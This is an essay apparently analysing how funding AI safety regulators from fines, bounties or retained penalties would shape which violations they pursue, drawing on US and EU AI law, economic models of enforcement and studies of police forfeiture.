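# Funding AI safety enforcement from fines: effects on which violations are pursued

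## How fines can pay for enforcement, and where AI fines go now

Governments pay for most law enforcement out of taxes. An agency gets its budget from the legislature and hands any fines it collects to the treasury. Fines can also pay for enforcement directly, with the agency keeping some of the money or some of it going to the person who reported the violation. American lawmakers have used versions of this approach against health care fraud, unpaid taxes and securities violations. Legislatures are now writing rules for artificial intelligence (AI), where the approach is appealing because a regulator needs expensive technical staff and the companies it oversees can afford large fines.

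An enforcer that depends on fines for its funding may have a financial reason to prefer some cases to others. An AI regulator funded this way might pursue violations that are large or easy to prove, and give less attention to dangers that are serious but hard to attribute to anyone.

An imaginary regulator has enough staff for one more investigation this year and two possible cases. In the first, a developer missed the legal deadline for publishing its safety plan, which anyone can confirm by checking the company's website. The fine would be $1 million, and the regulator's lawyers estimate a 90% chance of winning and 100 staff days of work. In the second, the regulator suspects that a dozen developers have each cut back the safety tests they run before releasing a model. No accident has happened. To win, the staff would have to show that the testing was inadequate, against testimony from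 the companies' own experts. The fines would total $5 million, and the lawyers estimate a 10% chance of winning and 1,000 staff days of work.

The *yield* of a case is the penalty money an enforcer can expect from it per unit of staff time. For the missing plan, that is 0.9 × $1,000,000 ÷ 100, or $9,000 per staff day. For the thin testing, it is 0.1 × $5,000,000 ÷ 1,000, or $500 per staff day. Yet the thin testing may well be more dangerous. It poses a *diffuse risk*, a danger spread over many people, firms or years, with no single victim, event or culprit that is easy to prove.

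In this example, the case with the bigger fine has the lower yield, so a regulator trying to maximize yield would take the small, certain case. The same regulator would pursue the big case if the numbers were different, for instance if one rich company faced a $500 million fine for a single well-documented breach. The prediction that fine-funded enforcers prefer large violations is therefore separate from the prediction that they prefer easily penalized ones, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

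The worry involves three separate claims. Funding a regulator from fines may increase enforcement overall, it may change which violations the regulator pursues, and it may take effort away from violations that bring in little money, which economists would call *displacement*. The third claim does not follow from the other two, because displacement requires a limit on total effort. If the regulator wins its $1 million and uses it to hire more investigators, it might get to the thin testing after all, and sooner than a regulator on a fixed budget would have.

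### One fine, five destinations

Suppose the regulator picks the missing plan and wins. What the $1 million does to its next choice depends on where the money goes.

Money from fines usually all goes to the general treasury, so winning a case doesn't change the regulator's budget for the next year. American federal law makes this the default. The law professors Lemos and Minzner (2014) explain in *For-Profit Public Enforcement* that, under the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, an official who receives money for the government from any source must deposit it in the Treasury as soon as practicable and "without deduction for any charge or claim", unless another statute makes an exception. Virtually every state has a comparable rule. The federal rule applies even to minor sums. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, asked about the interest that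 builds up on unpaid court judgments against violators, GAO, the audit office of Congress, replied that it knew of no statute exempting that money. Civil penalties from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which is a closer model for AI because it regulates safety, also go to the Treasury, according to Graduate School USA's *How to Analyze Miscellaneous Receipts and Gifts in Federal Appropriations*.

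A regulator in this position has no budgetary reason to favor the missing plan, but it may have other reasons. Lemos and Minzner argue that agencies which hand over every dollar still like big recoveries, because money is easy to understand and compare. An agency can easily announce a record fine, but it has a much harder time conveying the value of an order to change some practice, especially when the benefit is uncertain and years away. Lemos and Minzner also cite an older argument that salaried government lawyers avoid difficult cases in favor of ones they can easily win. Both tendencies would discourage the thin-testing investigation even without fine-funding. The fair comparison for a fine-funded regulator is therefore a salaried one that also prefers easy wins.

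A *penalty retention* rule lets the regulator put the $1 million into its own budget and spend it on salaries, rent or anything else the agency needs. If the legislature cuts the agency's grant because fines will make up the difference, the agency needs similar fines next year just to stay the same size. One example of retention is a 2004 law that let the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, hire private firms to collect unpaid taxes and let the agency keep up to 25% of the proceeds for its own collection work. The use of private collectors caused a long controversy, but Lemos and Minzner found hardly any public objection to the IRS keeping a share.

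Some agencies that keep the fines they collect can spend them more freely than others. *Observations on Agency Spending Authorities*, a GAO report, distinguishes collections that an agency can spend only after a further vote of Congress from collections it can spend without one. A yearly vote makes next year's staffing depend less on this year's fines, since Congress can decline to pass the money on. It is hard to say how much American agencies keep in total. They collected more than $83 billion in fines and penalties between 2010 and 2015, according to a House report described in *Report Summarizes Agency-Imposed Fines and Penalties*. Some of that went to the Treasury, some went to other agencies, and some stayed with the agencies that collected it.

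A *revolving fund* is a stricter form of the same thing. Penalties go into an account that the enforcer can spend only on further enforcement, so the $1 million would pay for the next investigation, and the fine from that investigation would pay for another. Congress set up such an account in 1996 for health care fraud. Criminal fines, forfeited assets and civil penalties from health care cases go into it, and the Justice Department, the health department and the FBI use it to bring more cases. Lemos and Minzner looked for serious debate about this in the legislative record and found only bland references to a "stable funding source", even though the income depends partly on winning cases. Many states have similar funds for their attorneys general.

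The other destinations for a fine are outside the agency. Suppose an employee told the regulator about the missing plan. A payment to that employee is a *bounty*, usually a share of the penalty. With a *bounty pool*, the $1 million goes into a fund with penalties from many other cases, and the fund pays the employee, who would receive $200,000 if the share were 20%. The SEC and its counterpart for commodities and derivatives, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), pay whistleblowers this way. The fine adds nothing to the regulator's own budget. The financial incentive applies to the potential whistleblower, so any pull toward lucrative violations affects which tips the regulator receives, before it chooses which cases to pursue.

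Finally, the money can go straight from the case to the person who brought it. In a *qui tam suit*, a private person, the *relator*, sues on the government's behalf and takes a share of whatever the court awards or the defendant agrees to pay. With a 20% share of $1 million, the relator gets $200,000 and the government $800,000. The main American example is the False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the government. Whistleblowers account for around 70%, or nearly $53 billion, of the civil fraud money that the Justice Department recovered between 1987 and 2023, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. A relator has more influence than a tipster over which cases are pursued, because the relator can start the lawsuit.

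Real systems combine these funding methods. Money recovered in a single qui tam suit over false medical bills can be split between the relator (the whistleblower who brought the suit), the health care fraud account and the Treasury.

### From bounties to salaries

Paying officials a salary and no share of the fines is fairly recent in the United States. The legal historian Parrillo (2014) recounts in *The Banishment of the Profit Motive from American Government* that in the nineteenth century, prosecutors received a fee for each conviction and tax collectors received a percentage of the evasion they uncovered. Parrillo calls these payments bounties too, though they went to officials, not outside informants.

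Legislators used bounties to get unpopular laws enforced. Until the middle of the century, unpaid or barely paid neighbors did much of the enforcing, part-time and in rotation, and this worked as long as the community broadly agreed with the law. Then Congress, the states and the big cities began to impose permanent federal excise taxes, steeply rising property taxes, and bans on alcohol and gambling, which many communities opposed. Part-time constables were unwilling to enforce these laws against their neighbors, but officers paid by bounty would.

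The bounties produced a great deal of enforcement but did not reduce resistance. Parrillo thinks they quite possibly made it worse, because people comply more readily with an authority when they can believe its motives are disinterested. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, lawmakers moved enforcers onto salaries, largely to make them look less self-interested. Lemos and Minzner draw a further complaint from Parrillo's book, that officers with a profit motive had little reason to overlook a violation and so failed to make the small decisions *not* to enforce that keep a legal system tolerable.

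This history offers limited evidence about AI fines. It supports the claim that paying enforcers out of penalties increases enforcement. It also gives some support to the claim that the mix of cases changes, at least for trivial violations, since officers pursued some that a salaried colleague would have ignored. But neither complaint was about officers neglecting serious but unprofitable crimes, so the episode provides little evidence on whether profitable cases displace serious ones. The resistance also came from large numbers of ordinary people, whereas rules for advanced AI apply to a small group of companies with good lawyers. A version of the trust problem could still appear, because several AI laws depend on companies reporting their own safety incidents, and a company might report less candidly to a regulator that needs its fines.

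Parrillo sees a partial return of the old bounty system in the qui tam suits that multiplied after Congress strengthened the False Claims Act in 1986. Parrillo thinks lawmakers' original reasons for abolishing bounties also count against such incentives today, though not necessarily decisively. One difference from the old system is that the relators who bring these suits, and their lawyers, are not officials, so the state can use their greed and still present itself as disinterested. An agency that keeps the fines it collects cannot do that as easily, which makes penalty retention closer than qui tam suits to the system legislators abolished a century ago.

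### Where AI fines go now

The European Union's AI Act has three articles on fines, and only one of them settles who gets the money.

Article 99 of the EU AI Act covers most companies that make or use AI systems and has each member state write its own penalty rules. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, a law firm's copy of the articles as they stood before the amendments of July 2026, includes ceilings for the fines, a long list of factors to weigh in setting them, and a duty to report them to the European Commission every year. It has no rule on who receives the money, so each member state can send AI fines to its treasury, and nothing in the article stops it from letting the authority keep them instead.

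Article 100 of the EU AI Act clearly sends fines to the Union's general budget. It covers only fines that the EU's data protection supervisor imposes on the Union's own institutions, not fines on companies.

For the most advanced AI, the important provision is Article 101, which lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models, those that can handle many different tasks. The Commission's *Article 101* page, with the text as of July 27, 2026, also contains no rule on where the money goes. The best guide is the Commission's treatment of antitrust fines. It explains that these enter the general EU budget without being earmarked for any particular expense, and that member states contribute correspondingly less the following year. The news site The Next Web reported that when Google paid a €4.6 billion antitrust fine, this reduced what national governments owed the EU. AI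 fines will probably be handled the same way, in which case the officials who investigate model providers gain nothing from a large fine. This is useful because Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for ignoring a request for documents as for breaking the Act's substantive rules, so a Commission funded by its own fines would have a strong incentive to pursue ignored requests.

In the United States, the binding rules for frontier AI (the most capable models) come from the states, mainly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A similar Illinois bill, SB 315, was awaiting signature in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a common framework in the three, with published safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reporting, enforcement and whistleblower protection. Where a penalty goes depends on each state's budget law as well as its AI statute.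 States usually send penalties to the treasury, but their attorneys general may often keep part of what they win in antitrust or consumer protection cases in separate funds. An AI penalty could go to one of those funds if the fund's terms are broad enough or the AI statute sends it there. It is reasonable to presume, though not certain, that penalties in California, New York and Illinois would go to the treasury.

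There is no comparable federal statute yet, only drafts. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, has penalties of up to $1 million a day but would fund the federal AI standards center from other sources. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan lists $100 million a year from Congress for 2027 to 2029, plus fees from large developers and from the private organizations that would check their models. Such a fee is a *levy*, which every regulated firm pays whether or not it breaks a rule, so the center's income would not depend on finding violations.

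*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three later, more ambitious proposals that were before Congress on December 4: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Under the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, any fines collected under these bills would go to the Treasury unless Congress wrote an exception allowing them to fund the regulator.

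The White House has meanwhile relied on voluntary agreement. In *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'...*, the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) describes the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026 as a set of voluntary commitments. Hashim and colleagues report that the administration has since set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. Voluntary commitments carry no statutory fines, so the accord generates no money for an enforcer to keep or share.

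### Protection without rewards

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is the federal proposal closest to a bounty scheme, but it would not give whistleblowers a share of any penalty. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who also led the 1986 revival of the False Claims Act, introduced it on May 15, 2025 with a bipartisan group of colleagues. The bill would bar employers from firing, demoting, threatening or blacklisting a worker for reporting an AI danger to a regulator, Congress or a manager. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and damages that include legal costs. Most American whistleblower statutes only protect people, and just a few also pay them, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*.

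Luskin attributes the lack of rewards to Congress typically offering them only when it passes broad standards for an industry, which it has not done for AI. Another reason is that the bill protects workers who report a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even when the company has broken no law. That protection is the bill's main attraction for people worried about advanced AI, since many of the dangers they have in mind are still legal. But when no law has been broken there is no penalty, so a bounty set as a share of the penalty would pay nothing.

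Protection of this kind does not steer reports toward violations with large penalties, because the worker's compensation depends on the wages and other losses that the retaliation caused. Someone who reported a vague, industry-wide slide in testing standards would get the same compensation for the same losses as someone who reported a provable and expensive breach. But the bill gives no one a positive reason to come forward, and an employee with millions of dollars in company shares may want more than the chance to sue.

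The bill has moved slowly. The U.S. Senate record shows that it was referred to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical language as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) judged that this was the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. On August 20, they were still urging Congress to close gaps in it.

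Fine-funded enforcement of AI safety rules is mostly an idea so far. The EU lets member states fund enforcement this way but doesn't require it, some American states may already do so through older funds for their attorneys general, and the US federal government has no AI penalties that could fund it. Other laws already offer bounties for reporting some misconduct by AI companies. An employee who shows the SEC that a company misled investors about its AI may qualify for an award, and a relator can sue an AI vendor that defrauds the government. Because these programs require a lie to investors or a false claim for payment, an employee who knows of a danger that the company has never lied about gets nothing from either.

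## Economic models of an enforcer paid from fines

Since the 1970s, economists have modeled enforcers who are paid from the fines they collect. Most of these models concern private enforcers, people or firms who catch violators and keep the fine, much as a relator keeps a share of a qui tam recovery. With some care, the reasoning also applies to a public agency under penalty retention, which has more to spend when it collects more. Economists largely agree that such enforcers respond to money, and to harm only so far as it brings in money. They disagree about whether this leads to too much enforcement or too little, which depends mostly on how many enforcers there are and how easily fines deter violations.

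### Removing the gain from bribes

The debate began with a worry about corruption. Suppose a salaried inspector catches a company in a violation that carries a $10 million fine. The inspector earns nothing extra by reporting it, and the company would pay up to $10 million to keep it quiet, so a $1 million bribe leaves both better off. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed removing this temptation by letting whoever catches the violator keep the whole fine. An enforcer due $10 million has no reason to accept a smaller bribe. Under the proposal, private people and firms would investigate and prosecute violations, including crimes, and an enforcer who lost a case would pay the defendant's legal costs.

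The argument holds only if the reward equals the fine. If the enforcer gets only 20% of a $10 million fine, any bribe between $2 million and $10 million leaves both sides better off. Garoupa and Klerman, in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement*, found this problem in early modern England. Private informers prosecuted many minor offenses and typically kept half the fine, and they often took money to drop a case. The problem was worst when the Crown gave one person the sole right to prosecute a type of offense. Complaints about one such monopolist, Sir Stephen Proctor, became so serious that James I had to imprison him in the Tower of London. Where anyone could prosecute, notorious violators sometimes refused to pay off an accuser, because another informer could bring the same case the next day.

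A reward larger than the penalty caused a different kind of corruption. A 1744 statute paid ten shillings to anyone who handed over a beggar, while the beggar faced only a few days in a house of correction. Captors paid people to beg and split the reward with them.

For AI enforcement, Becker and Stigler's argument supports bounties better than it supports letting an agency keep the fines it collects. Their remedy changes the incentives of the person who decides whether to report a violation, and a larger agency budget does little to change those incentives. When an agency keeps a $10 million fine, the inspector who found the violation still draws the same salary and is as open to a bribe as before.

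### High fines attract too much enforcement

Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, replied that enforcers who keep the fines will enforce too much. Their argument builds on Becker's earlier result that the state can save money on enforcement by catching fewer violators and fining them more. Suppose a violation does $1 million of harm. If the state catches every violator, a fine of $1 million is enough. If it catches one violator in ten and fines that one $10 million, each violator faces the same expected penalty, and the state needs far fewer investigators.

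Private enforcers collect the same $10 million as payment for catching a violator, so they will spend up to that amount to catch one. More enforcers will enter until the cost of catching a violator rises to the level of the fine. Their spending uses up the resources that the high fine was meant to save. A public agency that doesn't seek a profit can keep the fine high and its own staff small.

Competition among enforcers increases over-enforcement. In Landes and Posner's main model, there are many enforcers, each too small to notice that its own work reduces violations, and the first to catch a violator gets the fine. A monopolist would notice this effect and, at the same fine, enforce less, though still too much in Landes and Posner's view. A later survey, *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), compares the waste to overfishing in a common pool. It adds that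 private enforcers may not pay for an expensive information system, such as a fingerprint database, even if it is well worth having, because whoever builds it may not be able to capture the full benefit. A general method for testing AI models could have the same problem.

Although a single agency that keeps its fines has no rivals to compete with, Landes and Posner's theory still applies to its budget. They noticed that the Internal Revenue Service had repeatedly told Congress that another dollar spent on enforcement would bring in much more than a dollar of tax, and that Congress kept refusing the money, which a business would have borrowed. Landes and Posner think the refusals make sense as a limit on enforcement, since an agency that grew until the last dollar it spent on enforcement brought in only a dollar of revenue would enforce too much. Letting an agency keep its penalties weakens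 that limit, especially where it can spend them without a yearly vote.

The legislature could also restrain private enforcers by paying them less than the full fine. But this restores the incentive for bribery, because the violator would again pay more than the enforcer would receive. Landes and Posner respond that the state can punish bribery directly. If that works, though, it also weakens Becker and Stigler's reason for privatizing enforcement.

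Their article's discussion of violations that officials deliberately ignore bears most directly on the choice of cases. Legal rules nearly always forbid more than lawmakers intended, because nobody can write a rule that fits every situation. Police let minor traffic offenses go, and air traffic controllers allow airlines to break spacing rules that are stricter than safety requires. An enforcer who keeps the fine would bring every case that returned more than it cost. If two violations carried the same fine and were equally hard to prove, that enforcer would give them equal attention, even if one were harmless and the other dangerous.

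Landes and Posner mention another abuse that would matter a great deal for AI safety. An enforcer who knows that someone is about to commit a crime can wait until it is complete, to collect a heavier penalty than an attempt would bring. They doubt that such abuses would be more common among private enforcers, because public enforcers commit them too and an enforcer who waits might lose the arrest to a rival. An AI regulator with no rivals would not face that risk. If its fines rose steeply once a model had caused damage, it would earn less by stepping in early.

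### Deterrence shrinks the enforcer's income

Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, identified the opposite danger, that an enforcer paid from fines may enforce too little. Its revenue falls as enforcement deters more violations, but keeping the chance of detection high costs money even when hardly anyone breaks the law. A tax-funded agency can spend more than it collects in fines, and Polinsky shows that it often should when violations are very harmful. An enforcer that must break even can't do that, so it will deter fewer of these violations than it should.

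Buechel and Muehlheusser (2014), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats*, put this effect into one curve. Let *p* be the chance that the enforcer detects a violation, and let *T* be the fine. A firm that is thinking of violating expects to pay *pT* on average, so it goes ahead only if its gain is larger than *pT*. Gains differ from firm to firm. Write *G(x)* for the share of firms whose gain would be *x* or less. Then *G(pT)* is the share of firms that the fine deters, and 1 − *G(pT)* is the share that violate. The enforcer catches a fraction *p* of the violators, so the share of all firms that it catches is

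*D(p) = p(1 − G(pT))*

More monitoring raises the chance that a violation is detected and lowers the share of firms that commit one. The product of the two, *D(p)*, is the share of firms caught. It is zero without monitoring, rises as monitoring increases, and usually falls again once deterrence leaves few violators to find. Multiplying *D(p)* by the fine gives the enforcer's average income per firm.

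Suppose the gains from some violation are spread evenly from 0 to $100 million, and the fine is $80 million. If the chance of detection is *p*, the share of firms deterred is 0.8*p*, and the share caught violating is *D*(*p*) = *p*(1 − 0.8*p*). The slope of this curve is 1 − 1.6*p*, which reaches zero at *p* = 0.625. Ignoring the cost of monitoring, an enforcer maximizing income would therefore choose a 62.5% chance of detection. The expected fine would be $50 million, half the firms would violate, and income would average $25 million per firm. Making detection certain would reduce the share of firms that violate to 20% and income to $16 million per firm.

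A legislature that sees only the number of penalties may not notice lax enforcement. Among 100 of these firms, 20 violate if detection is certain, and the enforcer penalizes all 20. If the chance of detection is 25%, 80 firms violate and the enforcer again penalizes 20. Buechel and Muehlheusser prove that if the legislature can pay only according to the number of penalties, an enforcer who cares only about pay and effort will always choose the laxer of two detection levels that produce the same number, because it takes less effort. No payment scheme of this kind, however generous, will get such an enforcer to raise the chance of detection above the level that produces the most penalties.

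Raising the fine doesn't reduce violations in this example. With a fine of $100 million, the enforcer's income peaks at a 50% chance of detection, and half the firms still violate. The enforcer still collects $25 million per firm, but with less monitoring. Buechel and Muehlheusser find that for some other patterns of gains, a higher fine can even leave more firms violating. So a fine-funded enforcer may well prefer violations with large fines, because they bring in more money for each unit of effort, and yet monitor them less.

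All this applies only to an enforcer effective enough to deter violations. A new agency that detects 5% of violations catches 4.8% of firms in the example. If it doubles its detection rate to 10%, it catches 9.2% and nearly doubles its income, so it has a strong financial reason to grow. The fine also has to be large compared with the gains. If the fine were only $1 million, as for the missing safety plan, while the gains still ran up to $100 million, certain detection would deter just 1% of firms. Income would rise almost in proportion to monitoring, so the enforcer would have no reason to limit it, though the public would get little from its work except the money. AI developers racing to release a model may face roughly these incentives if the fines are small.

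Buechel and Muehlheusser then drop the assumption that inspectors care only about pay and effort, and find that a bounty can reduce monitoring. In their example, the fine equals the largest gain any firm could make, and an inspector regards the effort of complete monitoring as a loss of 1 unit. An inspector who regards universal violation as a loss of only 0.4 units chooses a 20% chance of detection without a bounty, and a bounty of 1 unit per catch raises that to 35%. An inspector who regards universal violation as a loss of 1.6 units chooses 80% without a bounty, and the same bounty lowers that to 65%. The second inspector already deters most violations without a bounty, so they can earn more bounties by monitoring less and letting violations increase.

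People who work at an AI safety regulator probably care more than most about the dangers, so this result weighs against paying them for each violation they catch. The result also assumes that the money goes to the person who decides how hard to look for violations. Under penalty retention, that decision would more likely fall to the agency's leadership, who may worry about the budget as well as the danger.

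### Minor and major offenses

Garoupa and Klerman (2002), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with a Rent-Seeking Government*, modeled a government that uses enforcement mainly to raise revenue. They concluded that it would be harsher on minor offenses, such as parking violations, and more lax on major ones than a government that seeks the public good. This result holds only if offenders are rich enough.

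Adding a monitoring cost to the example with an $80 million fine shows why. Following Polinsky's method, suppose that this cost rises in proportion to the chance of detection, and that certain detection costs $16 million per firm. A public-spirited agency would weigh the harm from violations, the firms' gains and the cost of monitoring. A single enforcer that keeps all the fines would maximize its income minus the cost of monitoring. Competing enforcers that keep the whole fine would increase monitoring until they only broke even. The chance of detecting a violation in each case would be as follows.

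| Harm from each violation | Best for society | Single enforcer that keeps the fines | Competing enforcers who keep the fines |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $40 million | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| $60 million | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| $100 million | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The single enforcer chooses 50% detection in every row because the harm doesn't affect its income. That is twice what society would want for the least harmful violation and half what it would want for the most harmful one. "Major" here refers to the harm. The fine is $80 million in every row, so Garoupa and Klerman's result is not evidence that an enforcer neglects violations with large fines.

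The enforcer in these models can buy as much monitoring as it likes for each kind of offense, so work on minor offenses does not displace work on major ones. The enforcer is lenient on a major offense because deterring it further would cost money.

The condition about offenders' wealth matters because wealth limits the fine they can pay. If firms could pay only $40 million, and monitoring were again free, the enforcer's income would keep rising until detection was certain. An enforcer seeking revenue would then be as strict as possible with major offenses. Large AI developers can pay a great deal, so the condition may hold for them, at least if the law allows fines that are large compared with what they gain from violations. It is less likely to hold for a small startup.

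The table also helps explain why Polinsky disagrees with Landes and Posner. Landes and Posner conclude that even a monopolist enforces too much, which is right for the first row but wrong for the last. They assume that the legislature has set the fine below the most that offenders could pay. When the harm is very large, the fine is already at that limit, and the monopolist's reluctance to deter becomes the bigger problem.

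The state can correct competing enforcers more easily than a monopolist. Polinsky shows that it can usually get the right amount of enforcement from them by choosing the right bounty. In the first row, a bounty of $20 million per catch, a quarter of the fine, would bring detection down to the ideal 25%. But a violator facing an $80 million fine could then offer an enforcer $30 million to look away, which is the problem Becker and Stigler wanted to solve. With a monopolist, the chance of detection in this example never goes above 62.5%, however large the bounty.

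The "best for society" column counts the violating firms' gains as a benefit, an assumption that is standard in this literature but open to dispute. Stigler (1974) objected in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that society has declared the pleasures of murder or arson illicit. If the gains don't count, certain detection is best in all three rows, and the single enforcer is too lax in all of them. The standard assumption seems easier to defend for AI than for arson, since a company that skips a required test may bring a useful product to market sooner. Still, anyone who thinks those gains are trivial beside the danger has much more reason to worry about lax enforcement than about harsh enforcement.

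### Work that nobody can count

Each of the models so far assumes that the enforcer can count the violations it catches and that more effort produces more detection. Much of a safety regulator's work is harder to measure. Stigler complained that agencies chose "numerous, easy cases" to improve their record. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, reported that in fiscal 1966 it had inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases in its work on fur and textile labels. He objected that such figures don't show whether the agency was doing too much or too little. He wanted agencies to minimize the damage from violations plus the cost of enforcement, which would lead them to pursue frequent violators and those who did the most damage.

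Stigler was writing about agencies with ordinary budgets, so funding enforcement from fines would strengthen a preference that salaried enforcers already have. How much it would do so is an empirical question.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) gives a general model of the problem. A worker has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, rewarding the measurable ones draws effort away from the others. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. When the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer may do better paying only a fixed salary. Of the economic models here, this one gives the clearest support for displacement, but it requires the tasks to compete for attention and would not apply if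 doing one made the others easier.

The imaginary regulator from the previous section has this problem. Its case over a missing safety plan would yield $9,000 per staff day, and its case over thin testing would yield $500 per day. If the regulator keeps the fines it collects and has a fixed number of staff, each staff day spent on the testing case costs it $8,500 in expected income.

A regulator that could hire more people might still make the same choice. Suppose a staff day costs $1,000, so that the missing-plan case costs $100,000 and brings in $900,000 on average, while the testing case costs $1 million and brings in $500,000. An enforcer that wanted only profit would never take the testing case, however many investigators it could hire. A regulator that cared about safety could take both, using the $800,000 surplus from the easy case to cover the $500,000 loss on the hard one. The same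 funding rule could therefore leave work on diffuse risks unfunded or pay for it, depending on what the agency's leaders want and whether they are free to spend the surplus.

The easy cases may also run out. Publishing a safety plan costs little, so companies gain little by missing the deadline, and nearly all will publish on time once a regulator reliably fines late companies. In terms of the detection curve, a low expected fine is enough to deter violations with small gains. A regulator that relied on these fines would have to find another source of income, perhaps by interpreting the paperwork rules more strictly or by moving on to harder cases. None of these models predicts which it would do. Police departments that keep fines and seized property provide evidence of how real agencies respond.

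### AI regulators paid per catch

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) applies this kind of reasoning to AI. It models a *regulatory market*, which Clark and Hadfield proposed in 2019. The government sets safety targets, and every AI company must hire a licensed private regulator to check that it meets them. In the model, the government can't see how good a regulator is, so it has to choose a payment rule that gives regulators a reason to be good.

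Each regulator decides whether to invest in skilled staff and better tools for testing AI systems. Investing costs 1 unit of profit. In the main simulations, investing gives the regulator a 60% chance of detecting an unsafe company, while a regulator that doesn't invest detects nothing.

The companies see what their regulator has done before choosing how to behave. A company can always do its safety work, always skip it, or do it only when its regulator has invested. Companies compete in pairs to be first to market with a new AI capability, which earns a large prize. In one of the main simulations, skipping safety work lets a company move 1.5 times as fast but carries a 60% risk of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. When a regulator catches an unsafe company, it slows the company to half the speed of a safe one. Under these conditions, the companies would be better off as a group if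 they all did their safety work, but without a good regulator they tend to end up skipping it.

Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay regulators. With *bounty incentives*, a regulator receives a payment only when it catches an unsafe company. With *vigilant incentives*, every regulator receives a payment, and the government takes it back if it finds that the regulator missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units, a regulator's expected profits are as follows.

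| How the companies behave | Bounty, regulator invests | Bounty, regulator doesn't invest | Vigilant, regulator invests | Vigilant, regulator doesn't invest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator invests | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most. Under bounties, a regulator that invests scares its companies into behaving safely, so it catches nobody and loses the 1 unit it spent, while a regulator that does nothing loses nothing. Under vigilant incentives, a regulator that invests keeps its payment and makes 0.2 units, while one that does nothing misses the unsafe companies and must return the payment. To make investing worthwhile, the payment only has to be larger than the extra cost of being a good regulator.

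Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tended to copy their more successful peers. With bounties, regulators learned not to invest, and companies behaved as though there were no regulation. With vigilant incentives, many regulators invested and unsafe behavior became less common. It didn't disappear, because when companies get into the habit of being safe whatever the regulator does, a lazy regulator earns 1.2 units and a diligent one only 0.2 (top row). Regulators then become complacent, and some companies start cutting corners again.

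The bounty in these simulations was small. Even when every company is unsafe, a regulator that invests expects to earn 0.6 × 1.2, or 0.72 units, which doesn't cover its costs. A bounty above about 1.67 units would make investing worthwhile in that row, but not in the bottom row, where a good regulator has nobody left to catch, so the main argument against bounties still holds.

That argument depends heavily on how the companies respond. In its model, companies can see whether their regulator has invested, and they all switch to safe behavior when it has. In Buechel and Muehlheusser's model, firms gain different amounts from violating, so some keep violating and the enforcer chooses an intermediate level of detection. If AI companies differ in this way, regulators paid by bounty might do too little without giving up entirely. The same would be true if companies couldn't tell a good regulator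 from a bad one.

Competition among the regulators doesn't make the bounty work either, although Landes and Posner warn that competition produces too much enforcement. In their model, anyone can catch any violator, so an enforcer loses almost nothing by deterring people whom someone else would probably have caught. But in Bova and colleagues' model, each company answers to one regulator, which bears the full loss of income when that company becomes safe. A public AI agency that kept its fines would be closer to this regulator, while a bounty open to every employee and outside researcher would be closer to Landes and Posner's model.

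Vigilant incentives have practical problems, several of which Bova and colleagues raise. The government has to pay even when nothing is going wrong. Private firms may not want to enter a business where one missed violation could ruin them, and a regulator could still collude with the companies it checks. In the model, an ordinary government regulator with the same 60% detection rate would deter unsafe behavior more completely, but it would also slow companies down when the risk was too small to justify the delay.

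The hardest requirement to meet is that someone must discover the violations the regulators missed. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need to monitor AI companies independently and understand the latest systems. This might work for an accident that investigators can trace to one company's skipped test. But if a dozen companies each test a little less every year and nothing has yet gone wrong, the government may never find a violation that the regulators missed, in which case the regulators will keep their payments whether or not they looked for violations.

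## Studies of police who keep fines and seized property

American police departments have paid for part of their work out of fines and seized property for decades, so researchers can observe how enforcers behave when only some cases bring in money. In 2012, fines and forfeitures equaled 15% of operating expenses in the average department, nearly a third in one department in ten, and more than 90% in one in a hundred (Makowsky, Stratmann and Tabarrok, 2019, *To Serve and Collect*).

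There is fairly good evidence that police do more of the work that brings in money, but much weaker evidence that serious crimes get less attention as a result.

### Taking property without a conviction

Much of this research concerns *civil asset forfeiture*, in which the government takes property linked to a suspected crime by bringing a case against the property itself, such as *U.S. v. One 2003 Mercedes Benz CL500*. It doesn't have to convict the owner, or even charge anyone. Few owners go to court to get their property back. Because the case is against the property, the owner has no right to a free lawyer and often has to prove that the property wasn't connected to a crime. In Illinois, an owner who wants to contest a seizure must usually post a bond of $100 or 10% of the property's value, whichever is greater, and loses that money even after winning.

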